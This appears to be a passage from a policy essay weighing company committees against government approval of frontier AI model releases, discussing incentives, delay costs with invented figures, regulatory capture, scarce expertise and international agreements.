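| Power to pool evidence | One company's users | One company, plus what rivals share | All companies |
| Likely error | Wrong release | Wrong release | Needless hold, unless leaders want speed |
| Accountability | None before harm occurs | Board and shareholders | Courts and voters, if decisions are public |

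A company's committee has the best information about the company's own model because it can question the people who built the model and order another test. It knows less about what criminals are planning. Deployment feedback provides some of that information by showing what users do, but not for models the company holds back.

Government review has better incentives only in that officials do not profit from a release. An official who fears a disaster more than a delay may hold releases needlessly, but one whose president wants American companies to move fast may feel pressure to approve them. The cut from 90 days to 30 suggests that the pressure to move fast has been stronger in Washington. Committees tend to allow releases that should be held because the company earns money from releasing. Relying on feedback creates the same bias because harmless releases encourage bolder ones.

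Companies can act faster than governments. OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after first warning the public about it, and in that time it ran new tests and strengthened its safeguards. A 30-day government review could run during the same period, but a licensing process like the one for nuclear reactors would take too long. Developers can also get feedback faster than either process would allow, and may notice a new kind of fraud within hours.

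AI companies can pay experts more than governments can, and they usually see a new model first. Governments have still done well where they concentrated their effort, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its simulated corporate network.

A government's accountability depends on openness. People can challenge a published decision in court or vote against the politicians responsible, but they can't do either if the test is secret and they don't know whether a company took it. In that respect, the current American framework is hardly more accountable than a company committee. The committee at least answers to a board, although shareholders and the public may want different things from it.

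### The argument over government approval

Requiring approval makes most sense when a company would impose a large risk on people who have not agreed to it. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should not be alone in deciding what is "safe enough", as food and drug makers are not. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as test models against them. They also doubt that industry bodies are independent, because the leading developers pay for nearly all of their work. If approval were required, a careful company would also not have to fear that a careless rival would overtake it, at least in the countries where the rule applies.

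The objection to review that is easiest to measure is delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that approval holds up each release by 30 days and each day of delay costs society $50 million in lost benefits, for a total of $1.5 billion. If a catastrophe would do $100 billion of harm, the review has to reduce its probability by at least 1.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the harm would be $1 trillion, a reduction of 0.15 points is enough.

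Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 1% per release can therefore disagree about requiring government approval even if they agree on how competent governments are. The one who expects $100 billion of harm should reject the 30-day delay, even if review removed all the risk. The one who expects $1 trillion should accept it if review removed 15% of the risk. A regulator can narrow the disagreement by working alongside the developer's own testers. If that cut the added delay to 5 days, review would need to lower the chance of the smaller catastrophe by only 0.25 percentage points to justify the delay. The regulator could also require approval only for models that have crossed a capability threshold, and let defenders use those models during the review.

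Companies may also capture their regulator, so that it serves them instead of the public. Large developers could press for rules that only they can afford to follow, and officials who hope for a job at one of them may be reluctant to refuse a release. The 737 MAX shows that regulatory capture is a real danger. But a company's own committee is more exposed to such pressure, because the company already employs its members. Publishing the reasons for decisions, barring officials from moving straight to the companies they regulate, and funding the regulator in a way that does not depend on any one developer would each reduce the risk. A government might also abuse its power by holding up a release from a company that had offended it, which is a good reason to let developers appeal to a court.

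The shortage of experts is harder to solve. A regulator that could not understand the evidence would either approve whatever it received or refuse anything it could not follow. It could borrow specialists and use accredited outside testers, but there are few such people and they are in demand everywhere. This is a reason to begin regulation with a small number of models and a narrow set of dangers, such as biological weapons, where governments already employ people who understand the threat.

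Foreign competition limits what any one country can achieve by requiring approval. If American developers wait for approval while Chinese developers do not, the United States could lose its lead without making the world safer. How much it would lose depends on which activities need approval. If only public release required a 30-day review, a developer three months ahead of its foreign rivals would still release about two months before them, and it could continue research during the review. A country can also apply the rule to everyone who sells there, as Australia proposes.

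No domestic regulator can stop people from downloading a model whose weights a foreign company has published. That would take agreement between governments, and the two that matter most, the United States and China, have been reluctant. In November 2026, six governments and ten companies signed a voluntary declaration in which the companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.
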